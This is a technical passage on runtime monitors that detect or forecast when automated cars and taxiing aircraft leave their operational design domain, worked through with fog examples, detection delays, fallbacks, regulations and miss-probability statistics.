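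A critical warning also prompts the system to decide who should drive. It compares the expected results of automated and manual driving, using a forecast of the driver's alertness based on signals such as blinking. If manual driving looks better, the system asks the driver to take over. If the ODD is about to end but automated driving still looks better, for instance because the driver is distracted, the car makes an emergency stop.

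The simplest version works poorly for thickening fog because it does not include a trend. Its central forecast for any future time is the current estimate, so even when fog has been thickening for a minute, the forecast shows no further thickening. Ríos Insua and colleagues give this version as an example for short intervals, but their general equations also allow a model that estimates the rate of change.

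Suppose such a model tracks visibility for the car in the fog (the figures are illustrative). As before, the limit is 150 metres and visibility is falling by 2 metres per second. The standard error is 6 metres for the estimate of current visibility and 0.8 metres per second for the estimate of the rate. If the two errors are independent, the forecast for 10 seconds ahead has a standard error of √(6² + (10 × 0.8)²) = 10 metres.

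| Visibility now | Central forecast for 10 seconds ahead | Probability that visibility will be below 150 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 190 m | 170 m | 2% |
| 180 m | 160 m | 16% |
| 175 m | 155 m | 31% |
| 170 m | 150 m | 50% |
| 165 m | 145 m | 69% |

With thresholds of 20% and 60%, the standard warning comes at about 178 metres, 14 seconds before the expected exit, and the critical warning comes at about 167 metres, less than 9 seconds before it. A 10-second handover that starts at the critical warning would finish more than a second after the expected exit. If the forecast covers exactly the time the fallback needs, any threshold above 50% will usually trigger the warning too late.

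A model with the same spread but no trend gives a probability of only 2% at 170 metres. The probability reaches 20% at 158 metres, about 4 seconds before the exit.

Neither model can predict a sudden fog bank that cuts visibility from 300 to 160 metres in half a second. For such cases, Ríos Insua and colleagues add a separate warning, which the system issues when a new reading was very unlikely under the previous forecast. This warning shows that conditions no longer behave as the model assumes, but it does not predict anything.

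### Learning a monitor from simulated runs

Forecasting parameters requires a written limit and a sensor for each one. Hazem Torfah and colleagues developed a framework for cases in which developers have neither. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) applied a version of it to a simulated car.

The framework treats the driving system as a black box and starts from a safety specification, such as "never hit another object". It counts a sequence of sensor readings as inside the ODD if every possible continuation over the next d steps satisfies the specification. If two situations produce the same readings and only one of them can lead to a crash, those readings are outside the ODD. This definition describes where the system stays safe rather than where its developers intended it to work. An empty road in 120 metres of visibility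 might be inside this ODD even if the written limits exclude it, so a monitor learned in this way does not replace checks of those limits.

Developers learn the monitor in a loop:

1. They describe a situation in Scenic, a programming language for random traffic scenarios, and simulate many runs.
2. They keep only the values that the vehicle could measure in service. The simulator has each car's exact position, for example, but a real car would not.
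3. They cut the runs into short windows and label each one by whether the run breaks the specification d steps later.
4. They train a classifier to predict the label from the window.
5. They simulate new runs with the monitor switched on, collect the windows it got wrong (the counterexamples), add them to the training data and train again.

The labels are weaker than the definition because each simulated run has only one continuation. A window can get the label "safe" even if other continuations would have ended in a crash. The definition may also be too strict to be useful. Cluitmans points out that it requires an alarm even if only 0.1% of continuations break the specification.

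Cluitmans tested three scenarios in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. The monitor received the distance to the parked car from each front corner, the rate at which each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It used five successive readings to predict 1 second ahead, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The classifier was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can read. Training had 50 rounds, each adding 2,000 runs.

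In the first scenario, the cars crashed whenever they were in the same lane, and only then. The monitor also received a signal for "same lane", so the tree needed only one test and no crashes occurred. This shows that the software works but is little evidence of how well it predicts. The second scenario removed that signal. After about 20 rounds, the share of runs with a crash suddenly fell to almost zero, while the share with an alarm stayed about the same. In every run that still ended in a crash, the monitor had not raised an alarm a full second beforehand.

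In the third scenario, the car pulled out from behind the parked one. Few runs ended in a crash, but in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run, and Cluitmans judges that it was better near the start of training. Adding counterexamples therefore does not always improve a monitor. Only the second scenario gave an encouraging result, and it was limited to one parked car, perfect distance sensors and a warning time long enough for braking but far too short for a handover.

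Cluitmans also could not count false alarms. When the car brakes and no crash follows, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have prevented a crash. Restarting the simulation without the monitor could not show which, because it produced a different random run. If developers treat correct alarms as mistakes and feed those runs back into training, they train the monitor not to brake.

### Guarantees and groups of monitors

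A learned monitor will make some errors, so a guarantee for it has to be statistical. It usually takes the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate is within ε of the measured one". By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent test runs are enough. For ε = 1 percentage point and 99.9% confidence, that is about 38,000 runs. None of these runs can have been used in training, and multiple windows from one run do not count as separate tests. The guarantee applies only to runs from the same source as the tests, so tests in a simulator support a claim only about that simulator.

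Combining several monitors can also reduce errors. Cluitmans describes later work in which Torfah and colleagues trained a group of decision trees and either took a majority vote or chose the action with the least risk. If three monitors are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. With five monitors, it is wrong in 0.9%. But monitors that learned from the same simulator will share its gaps. If the simulator never produced spray from lorries, all five monitors may fail together in spray, and voting will not correct the error.

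### When the sensors may be wrong

Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the example of an aircraft that is about to land while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision, but it learns where the vehicles are only from a perception system that makes mistakes. Torfah's rule is to raise an alarm when

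Σ d(s) × μ(o | s) × r(s) > λ.

The sum covers every possible history s of the aircraft and vehicles. Here, d(s) is the probability of that history, μ(o | s) is the probability that it would produce the actual sensor readings o, r(s) is its risk, and λ is the highest acceptable risk. Dividing the sum by the overall probability of the readings gives the expected risk given those readings. Without the division, a rare set of readings would get a low score even if it occurred only in dangerous situations.

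As an illustration, suppose a vehicle is on the runway in 5% of approaches and the perception system misses it 10% of the time. When the runway is empty, the system correctly reports that it is clear 99% of the time. After one clear report, the probability that a vehicle is there is still 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If the monitor's limit is 0.1%, it raises an alarm even though the perception system has detected no vehicle. A second clear report lowers the probability to about 0.05%, but only if errors in the two reports are independent, which is doubtful when the images are a tenth of a second apart.

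Some events have no known probability, such as a ground driver's decision to cross. Torfah models them with Markov decision processes, which combine random events with choices that have no assigned probability. Other probabilities are uncertain because developers estimated them from limited data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes how to learn models that give a range for each probability instead of a single value. If the perception system misses between 5% and 20% of vehicles, the probability that a vehicle is present after one "clear" report is between 0.3% and 1.1%. A cautious monitor would use the higher figure.

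### Forecasting a safety margin with deep learning

Companies often buy a neural network from a supplier and cannot inspect its training data or internal values. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor for this situation. It forecasts a safety margin, such as how far an aircraft is from breaking a 5-metre limit, from the margin's past values, the network's past outputs and a description of the conditions. The monitor predicts unsafe behaviour, which may not coincide with an ODD exit.

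They studied two systems in simulation. In the first, a network used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft, which had to stay within 5 metres of the centreline and within 5° of its direction. They simulated 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds, varying the time of day, cloud cover and starting position. In the second, a network kept a car in its lane in fog, rain, snow or clear weather. They simulated 175 episodes of about 17 seconds, less than 1% of the total simulated time for the aircraft.

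The forecast is a probability distribution for each of the next 3 seconds, which the team took as a person's minimum reaction time. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen quantile of any of these distributions breaks the limit. With the 99.5% quantile, it raises an alarm whenever any of the 3 seconds has at least a 0.5% probability of a violation. The table shows precision and recall for predicted violations at that setting.

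| Forecasting model | Aircraft position: precision / recall | Aircraft direction: precision / recall | Car position: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 97% / 97% | 26% / 56% | 51% / 96% |
| DeepAR | 71% / 100% | 12% / 75% | 61% / 91% |
| MQCNN | 96% / 98% | 25% / 74% | 46% / 99% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 92% / 100% | 31% / 93% | 61% / 99% |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the best overall in all three cases. This network weighs the whole recent history and forecasts all future steps at once. DeepAR forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast to make the next, so its errors can accumulate.

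The near-perfect results for aircraft position probably overstate how well the models predict. In many runs, the steering network mistook a line more than 5 metres away for the centreline and kept following it. The reported figures imply about 49,000 test windows with a position violation, or roughly one for every second of test data from the runs with such violations. In most of these windows, the aircraft was probably already too far out, so a monitor could score well by predicting that it would stay there. Sharifi and colleagues did not compare their models with that simple rule. Direction violations were much rarer, at about 2,300 windows, so the direction results better indicate how well the models predict.

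Forecasting needed little computation. The Temporal Fusion Transformer took about 2 milliseconds per forecast and used at most 700 megabytes of memory, which is 17.5% of the memory of a small onboard processor. The team measured the time on a data-centre graphics card, so an onboard computer would probably be slower. DeepAR took 10 milliseconds or more for some of its 12-second forecasts, which is too slow for some control systems.

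### Lead time and false alarms

Developers can make a predictive monitor more cautious by lowering the probability at which it raises an alarm or by making it look further ahead. Both increase false alarms. The effect of the first appears in the Temporal Fusion Transformer's errors at three settings:

| Quantile | Aircraft position: missed / false | Aircraft direction: missed / false | Car position: missed / false |
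|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 729 / 348 | 867 / 345 | 56 / 13 |
| 95% | 131 / 1,677 | 420 / 1,753 | 12 / 55 |
| 99.5% | 17 / 4,026 | 154 / 4,809 | 2 / 97 |

For aircraft direction, the highest setting catches 713 more violations than the lowest but makes 4,464 more false predictions, about six for each extra violation caught. The test data cover roughly 22 hours of taxiing, so the highest setting's 4,809 false predictions amount to more than 200 per hour. Many are probably successive seconds of the same alarm, but the rate would still be far too high for a monitor that stopped the aircraft each time.

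Sharifi and colleagues consider false predictions less harmful than missed ones because false predictions cause delays, not accidents. That may be true for a taxiing aircraft but not for a car that stops on a motorway. Some false predictions are only early. If the monitor predicts a violation within 3 seconds and the violation happens after 4, the prediction counts as false, although the warning was useful.

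Forecasting further ahead causes more false alarms, because the effect of a small error in the estimated rate of change grows with every second of the forecast. Suppose visibility for the car in the fog is steady at 180 metres and the monitor raises an alarm when its central forecast is below 150 metres. With the same errors as before, a 10-second forecast gives a false alarm about once in 740 independent estimates, a 20-second forecast once in 25, and a 30-second forecast once in 9. Better sensors or a longer history can reduce the error in the estimated rate, but a longer history also makes the monitor slower to react when the fog starts to thicken.

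Sharifi and colleagues compared forecasts of an aircraft's position and direction 3 and 12 seconds ahead. The best overall score for each was lower at 12 seconds than at 3. DeepAR scored below the Temporal Fusion Transformer at 3 seconds but above it at 12, so developers should choose a model based on its performance at the lead time their fallback requires.

The problem is worse when exits are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of exits and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of normal minutes (illustrative figures). About half of its alarms are correct if one minute in 100 leads to an exit, but fewer than 1% are correct if one minute in 10,000 does. Testing on data with many exits therefore makes alarms look far more reliable than drivers would find them.

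### Exits that the simulator never produced

The main objection to learned predictors is that they may recognise simulated exits but not real ones. Dangerous exits are rare and hard to record, so developers train these predictors mostly on simulations. The simulations contain only conditions that someone thought to include, even when developers recombine scenes.

The published tests leave this objection largely unanswered. Sharifi and colleagues trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the last fifth of the same runs. The weather stayed the same throughout each run, so no exit was caused by changing weather. Cluitmans tested on new runs, but from the same simulated scenarios as the training data. Neither study shows what happens when the real world differs from the simulator.

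It is harder to tell whether a predictor is right in service, where the correct answers are not available. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) note this problem in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* for models whose surroundings have changed. If a predictor gives a low probability of an exit on an unfamiliar road, it may be right, or its training data may have contained nothing similar.

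One response is to test the predictor for weak points. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes testing around known failures and the edges of safe operation, using the results to set alarm thresholds, and using counterexamples to correct both the specification and the monitor. Sharifi and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They fitted a decision tree to their position monitor's scores and found that the monitor did worst on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. Developers could then simulate more cloudy afternoons or tell operators to be more careful in them. This approach finds weaknesses only in conditions that the simulator can produce.

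Forecasting measured values avoids part of the problem because it does not need examples of exits. Developers can also check the forecasts on real roads. If the monitor forecasts visibility 10 seconds ahead, the sensor measures the actual visibility 10 seconds later, so every hour of ordinary driving tests hundreds of forecasts. If visibility falls below the monitor's "5% worst case" 20% of the time, the monitor is underestimating how often visibility drops that low, and developers can discover this before any exit occurs. Accurate forecasts in light haze do not guarantee accurate ones in dense fog, but these tests still provide direct evidence from real driving, which a simulated crash cannot.

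The most practical response is to keep the ordinary ODD monitor running alongside the predictor. If the predictor misses an exit, the ordinary monitor can still detect it, as long as a sensor measures the relevant condition. The car in the fog then gets its alarm at 150 metres instead of 170, which is acceptable only if the fallback can still finish in time.

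## How much time the monitor has

Developers can calculate how late an alarm may come by starting from the harm and working backwards:

permitted detection delay = time from ODD exit to harm − time the fallback needs − time for decisions and computing

The time to harm depends on the situation and the fallback time on the vehicle's design, so developers can work out the permitted delay before they choose a detection method.

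### A car in thickening fog

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and its fallback is a controlled stop. Suppose also that its computer and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond to an alarm, and that it then brakes at 3 m/s². The car travels 12.5 metres before it starts braking and about 25² / (2 × 3) = 104 metres while braking, so it needs about 117 metres to stop.

The ODD requires visibility of at least 150 metres, and visibility is falling by 10 metres per second. The car can stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle hidden in the fog if visibility is at least 117 metres when the alarm comes. Visibility drops from 150 to 117 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the alarm has to come within that time after the car leaves the ODD. Those 3.3 seconds include the time the sensor and its software need to measure visibility.

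The CUSUM monitor described earlier had an average delay of 3 seconds when every frame was independent, and 13.5 seconds when only every fifth frame added information. The 3-second delay just fits in the time available. In 13.5 seconds, visibility falls by 135 metres, so developers would have to raise the alarm limit from 150 metres to about 252. The car would then stop in a lot of weather it can handle, such as steady haze with 200 metres of visibility.

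Both delays come from a model in which the monitor's score changes abruptly at the exit, but fog usually thickens gradually. Suppose the score starts to rise when visibility is 200 metres and reaches its full shift ten seconds later, at 100 metres. As in the earlier calculation for a gradual change, the alarm would come 9.7 seconds after the rise began. Visibility would by then be 103 metres, and the alarm would be 1.4 seconds too late.

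The 3 seconds is also an average. In the abrupt-change model, about a third of alarms would take longer than 3.3 seconds, and about one in a hundred longer than 6.4 seconds. An alarm limit of about 181 metres would make 99 alarms in 100 early enough. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the required miss probability.

The permitted delay is sensitive to every assumption, because it depends on the small difference between two larger distances. The table changes one assumption at a time:

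| Case | Distance needed to stop | Permitted detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 117 m | 3.3 s |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 77 m | 7.3 s |
| Speed of 28 m/s | 145 m | 0.5 s |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 91 m | 5.9 s |
| Braking at 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 169 m | none |
| Visibility falling by 2 m per second | 117 m | 16.7 s |
| Visibility falling by 20 m per second | 117 m | 1.7 s |

On the slippery road, the car cannot stop within 150 metres even if the alarm is immediate. A faster monitor would not fix this, because the fault is in the ODD, which should not allow 25 m/s on such a road at that visibility. Driving a fifth slower more than doubles the permitted delay, and few improvements to a monitor could match that.

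### Fallbacks and the time they need

A handover to the driver usually needs the most time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. It requires the system to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop the vehicle, except after a severe failure.

If the car in the fog keeps its speed during those 10 seconds, visibility falls by another 95 metres before the brakes take effect. The request would then have to come when visibility is 212 metres, about 6 seconds before the ODD exit, which is possible only with a forecast or a higher alarm limit. However, the regulation allows the car to slow down while it waits for the driver, and doing so immediately recovers most of the lost time. If the car slows by 1.5 m/s every second, a request at about 125 metres is early enough, because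 after 10 seconds the car is travelling at 39 km/h and needs only about 25 metres to stop.

The table compares the main fallbacks for a car at 25 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s². The times are illustrative, except for the 10 seconds, which comes from the regulation.

| Fallback | Time before it takes effect | Time until it is complete | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to the driver | Up to 10 s, or longer if the system waits longer | About 18 s if the driver does not respond and the car then stops | An alert driver |
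| Remote assistance | Time to connect and understand the scene | No guaranteed maximum | A working radio link |
| Controlled stop | 0.5 s | 8.8 s | Sensors that can still find a safe path |
| Simpler controller | A fraction of a second | Almost immediate | A controller that works in the new conditions |

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the automated system, for example by suggesting a route around an obstacle. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes directly. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that it is almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection for either. The vehicle therefore needs an automatic fallback in case the link fails. In the fog example, a remote operator would be most useful after the car had stopped, when a delay of a minute would matter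 less.

Switching to a simpler controller is the fastest response because the vehicle does not have to stop, but it helps only if that controller can handle the conditions that caused the alarm. For example, a conventional controller may replace a neural network whose training data did not include a particular runway marking. Switching will not help in dense fog if both controllers need the same camera.

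### What the road rules require

UN Regulation 157 has different rules for planned and unexpected events. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. At 25 m/s, with the 10-second wait for the driver and braking at 4 m/s², the request must come at least 16 seconds and about 330 metres ahead.

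Unplanned events may include bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings. The system has to ask the driver to take over "upon detection" of such an event, but the rule sets no time limit for detection. A car that took 13.5 seconds to detect fog and then immediately made the request would satisfy this clause, but it might still fail the broader requirement to leave enough time for a safe transition.

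The 10 seconds also do not ensure that the driver is ready. The system may treat the driver as available based on signs such as blinking or head movements in the previous 30 seconds. If those signs stop, it may warn the driver for another 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. The driver could therefore have been inattentive for some time before the request comes.

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers fully automated vehicles, including shuttles in a fixed area and cars that park themselves. The system must recognise limits on conditions such as fog, rain, light and road markings, detect when a condition no longer holds, and be able to anticipate exits from the ODD. When it reaches an ODD boundary, it must stop the vehicle in a safe condition. A person can take over manual driving only at a standstill, and a remote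 operator may not drive, so a controlled stop is the main fallback.

The provisions on ODD boundaries set no maximum detection delay. Because the stop begins at the boundary, the manufacturer has to put the boundary where a stop is still safe. The car in the fog has a margin of 33 metres, the difference between the 150-metre limit and the 117-metre stopping distance. Both the UN and EU regulations set a target of no more than 4 m/s² for braking in an ordinary automated stop, so developers can't normally gain time by planning to brake harder.

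A broader UN regulation on automated driving is close to adoption. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement is still a draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations notification, 2026).

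The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety argument and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer will therefore need to justify its own latency budget. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed clearer guidance on the stop, which would require the system to aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit, whether or not its design includes a person who can take over.

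China has also published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over when asked, must stop the vehicle itself if that person fails to respond, and must be able to change lanes while doing so.

### Margins, hysteresis and dwell times

A monitor that reacts to every crossing of a limit may switch back and forth. Suppose the limit is 150 metres of visibility, actual visibility is steady at exactly 150 metres, and a sensor gives one independent reading per second with a standard error of 6 metres. About half of the readings will be below the limit, so the monitor will switch between "inside" and "outside" about 30 times a minute. If each switch prompts a handover, the driver and the car will keep passing control to each other.

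Hysteresis prevents this by using two limits. For example, the monitor raises the alarm when visibility falls below 150 metres but clears it only above 180. If visibility stays at 150 metres, a reading above 180 occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million readings, or once every 40 days. However, the fallback also stays active if visibility recovers only to 170 metres, which is inside the ODD.

Hysteresis alone is not enough in patchy fog, where the true visibility may swing between 120 and 200 metres every 20 seconds. A minimum dwell time keeps the monitor in the alarm state for a set period, such as 60 seconds, even if visibility recovers.

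Developers should apply these delays to the return to normal driving, where waiting is usually safe. If the monitor also needs three successive low readings before it raises an alarm, waiting for the second and third takes 2 of the 3.3 seconds available.

A warning margin adds an earlier limit at which the vehicle can slow down or alert the driver. The warning time depends on how fast conditions are changing. With the warning at 180 metres of visibility and the alarm at 150, the driver gets 15 seconds if visibility falls by 2 metres per second, but only 3 seconds if it falls by 10. The DLR drone had a warning bound at 45 metres and a limit at 50, which gives 5 seconds of warning in a climb of 1 metre per second and 1 second in a climb of 5. A margin set in seconds keeps the warning time constant but requires a good estimate of the rate of change.

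The road rules also restrict when a vehicle can return to automated driving. Under UN Regulation 157, the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system after an automated stop. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) makes an exception for automated valet parking. If the car only appeared to leave the ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, it may continue as soon as the system confirms that the car is still inside. This is easier to justify in a car park than on a motorway, since these systems may not exceed 30 km/h.

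### Choosing the threshold for a runtime-assurance switch

ASTM F3269-21, the aviation standard for switching to a recovery function when an output crosses a preset threshold, gives little guidance on choosing that threshold.

The latency budget can be used to set the monitor's switching threshold. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline (the other figures are illustrative). Detection and switching take 0.5 seconds, and the recovery controller needs another 2 seconds to stop a sideways drift. If the aircraft drifts at 0.5 m/s for all 2.5 seconds, it moves 1.25 metres, so the monitor has to switch when the aircraft is 3.75 metres from the centreline. At 1 m/s, it has to switch at 2.5 metres.

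A fixed threshold of 3.75 metres would therefore trigger the switch too late during the faster drift, while one of 2.5 metres would cause needless switches during slow drifts. A threshold that depends on both position and drift rate would work for both, if the monitor can measure the rate accurately.

Torens and colleagues describe two published taxiing systems that use this architecture. Cofer and colleagues used cameras, position sensors and motion sensors to detect large deviations from the centreline. He, Schumann and colleagues checked for conditions that impair a neural network, such as time of day, blur and dirt, and switched to another network or a conventional controller. The second system is closer to ODD monitoring, but its limits were also fixed. Torens and colleagues found little published work on using the architecture to check inputs, so developers have few worked examples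 to follow when setting ODD thresholds.

### Domains that shrink when sensors degrade

An ODD exit can also happen when the weather and road stay the same. Suppose dirt on the sensors reduces the distance at which the car can detect a stationary obstacle from 150 to 100 metres. At 25 m/s, the car needs 117 metres to stop, so it is already going too fast.

A restricted operational domain is a reduced version of the ODD that reflects the system's current condition. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, summarise a design by Colwell and colleagues that updates this domain during operation:

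1. Health monitors check the state of sensors and other components.
2. A manager works out which restrictions the current faults require.
3. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside the restricted domain.
4. A supervisor selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

With a sensor range of 100 metres, the manager could limit the car to 67 km/h. This reduces the stopping distance to 67 metres and restores the earlier margin of 33 metres. Slowing from 90 to 67 km/h takes about 2.6 seconds, including the half-second response, compared with 8.8 seconds for a full stop. The car can then continue to a garage or a safer stopping place. UN Regulation 157 includes a limited form of this idea, since the system's maximum operating speed depends on current sensor and environmental conditions.

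Tactical decisions, such as whether to change lane, are too slow to deal with some faults. Nolte and colleagues point out that these decisions can take seconds, so a vehicle may also need a separate fallback layer that reacts much faster. If the sensor range drops suddenly to 50 metres, for example, the car may have to start braking before the main software has planned a new route.

The permitted domain also depends on what the vehicle will do next. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish continuing to drive with reduced performance from only stopping, since the two may require different remaining capabilities. They also check each direction around the vehicle separately. A car that has lost its right rear sensor may still be able to stop in its lane but not to move safely to a hard shoulder on the right.

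### When the fallback is outside its own limits

Conditions may continue to worsen during a controlled stop. If the car in the fog gets its alarm at the last safe moment, visibility is 117 metres. The stop takes 8.8 seconds, and if visibility keeps falling at the same rate, it will be 28 metres when the car comes to rest. Developers who tested the stop only inside the ODD, where visibility is at least 150 metres, would have no evidence for any part of this manoeuvre.

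If the exit goes undetected for longer, the stop starts in even worse conditions. An alarm 8 seconds after the exit comes when visibility is 70 metres, but the car still needs 117 metres to stop. The software may also need the camera to find the hard shoulder, and the fog may have disabled that camera. Both the normal driving function and its fallback can then fail for the same reason.

Brettin and colleagues describe a similar problem at roadworks. An automated vehicle reaches the limit of its ODD and asks a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the radio link deteriorates. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the automated system may be unable to stop it safely because the roadworks are outside its ODD. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

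They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can bring it to a stop with minimal risk. The same approach would help the car in the fog. Its developers would validate the stop over a wider range of conditions than normal driving, at least from 150 down to 28 metres of visibility, and would use sensors that still work in those conditions.

The stop must also be safe for other traffic. In earlier simulations of a remotely driven car on an urban road, Brettin and colleagues varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They concluded that braking in a straight line after losing the connection can be unsafe. On the foggy motorway, a driver approaching at 25 m/s would see the stationary car from only 28 metres away. Even with a one-second reaction and hard braking at 8 m/s², that driver would need about 64 metres to stop.

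Moving to the hard shoulder would reduce this danger. UN Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during an automated stop, which requires sensors that detect traffic beside and behind the car. Developers therefore need to test those sensors in fog, even though the ODD excludes it.

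## How reliable the monitor must be and how to show it

An ODD monitor can fail by raising no alarm at all or by raising one after the deadline for starting the fallback. Both count as misses, and the miss probability is the share of ODD exits that end in one. Developers can work out how high it may be from the harm they are prepared to accept:

harm rate = exit rate × miss probability × probability of harm after a miss

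Suppose a vehicle leaves its ODD once per 1,000 hours, 1% of missed exits lead to harm, and the target is at most one harmful event per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour (all illustrative). The miss probability may then be at most

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻², or 1%.

A vehicle that leaves its ODD every 10 hours would need a miss probability of 0.01%. Developers can relax this requirement without changing the monitor, for example by choosing routes with fewer ODD exits or by having the vehicle drive more slowly so that fewer misses cause harm.

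The probability of harm after a miss is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because developers have few missed exits to estimate it from. If it is really 10%, the miss probability can be at most 0.1%.

The formula also leaves out harm from the fallback. With one false alarm per 100 hours, this vehicle makes ten needless stops for every real exit. If one needless stop in 100,000 causes harm, those stops alone cause harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the entire target.

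### Hundreds of exits without a miss

A test gives 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 1% if a monitor with a miss probability of exactly 1% would pass it no more than 5% of the time. Such a monitor gets through n independent exits without a miss with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Allowing a miss or two requires more exits:

| Misses allowed | Exits needed | Chance of passing if the true miss probability is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
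|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A monitor twice as good as required would probably fail all of these tests. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need either a monitor about ten times better than the requirement or many more exits.

Teams also have to choose the number of allowed misses before testing. If a team plans for 299 exits but extends the test to 473 when it sees one miss, a monitor with a 1% miss probability has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

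At one exit per 1,000 hours, observing 299 natural exits takes about 299,000 hours of driving. That is 34 years for one vehicle driving day and night, or 299 days for a fleet of 100 vehicles each driving ten hours a day. But the fleet's exits may not be independent. If 50 vehicles drive into the same fog bank on the same morning, their exits provide much less evidence than 50 exits into separate fog banks.

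The team also has to find the exits that the monitor missed. These set off no alarm, so the team needs a separate reference, such as roadside visibility sensors or people reviewing complete recordings.

### Simulated, staged and replayed exits

Few developers can wait 299,000 hours, and they may have to start again after a major change to the software. Other sources of exits can replace much of the waiting:

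| Source | What it can replace | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of natural exits, each with an exactly known start, including ones too dangerous to stage | How real sensors behave in conditions that the simulator models badly or leaves out |
| Staged exits, such as artificial fog on a test track | Waiting for natural exits to test the real sensors, computers and brakes | Conditions that a track cannot reproduce or that nobody thought to stage |
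| Replay of recorded drives | Repeating the same drives after each change to the monitor's software | What would have happened after an alarm, since the recorded vehicle does not react, or what a different camera would have seen |

At 20 runs a day, a team could stage 299 exits in 15 days, but 299 runs through the same artificial fog mostly show how the monitor handles that fog. If the vehicles saved recordings only when an older monitor raised an alarm, the recordings available for replay include none of the exits that the older monitor missed. A new monitor that misses only those exits will get a perfect score.

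None of these sources shows how often each kind of exit happens on real roads. The overall miss probability is an average over the kinds of exit, weighted by how common they are:

miss probability = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

pᵢ is the share of exits of kind i, and mᵢ is the miss probability for that kind. Suppose fog causes 60% of exits, heavy rain 30% and snow 10%, and the monitor misses 0.5%, 1% and 5% of them respectively (illustrative figures). The total is 0.3% + 0.3% + 0.5% = 1.1%, just over the limit, and nearly half of it comes from snow. Tests can measure the miss probabilities, but the shares have to come from weather records or ordinary driving.

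Natural exits alone would probably not reveal the problem with snow. If only 9 of 299 exits involve snow and the monitor catches all 9, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss probability in snow is still 28%. This is a good reason to stage rare kinds of exit.

Simulated exits are more convincing when developers check them against staged ones. A team could run the same 50 exits on the track and in the simulator and compare the detection delays. If the simulated camera detects fog two seconds sooner than the real one, thousands more simulated runs will repeat that error.

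### Alarms that are mostly false

Suppose a vehicle exits its operational design domain once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches 99% of exits but raises ten false alarms in the same period. Its alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then 0.99 / 10.99, or about 9%. To make half of the alarms real, developers would have to cut false alarms to about one per 1,000 hours.

Low precision matters most when the fallback depends on a person. A driver who has taken over ten times for no reason may respond slowly to a real exit, leaving less time to take control. For an automated stop, precision matters less than how dangerous each stop is.

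The false-alarm rate is much easier to demonstrate than the miss probability, because every hour driven inside the ODD tests it. About 300 hours without a false alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per 100 hours. That is a thousandth of the driving needed to encounter 299 natural exits.

Developers can also set the ODD boundary to limit needless rejections. Christensen and colleagues derive the boundary from recorded data. They calculate its threshold from a set of valid data reserved for this purpose and a documented "false-exclusion budget", the share of valid conditions that the boundary may wrongly reject. The budget applies to single data points, so it does not directly limit alarms per hour, and it does not limit missed exits.

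### Scores for frames and scores for exits

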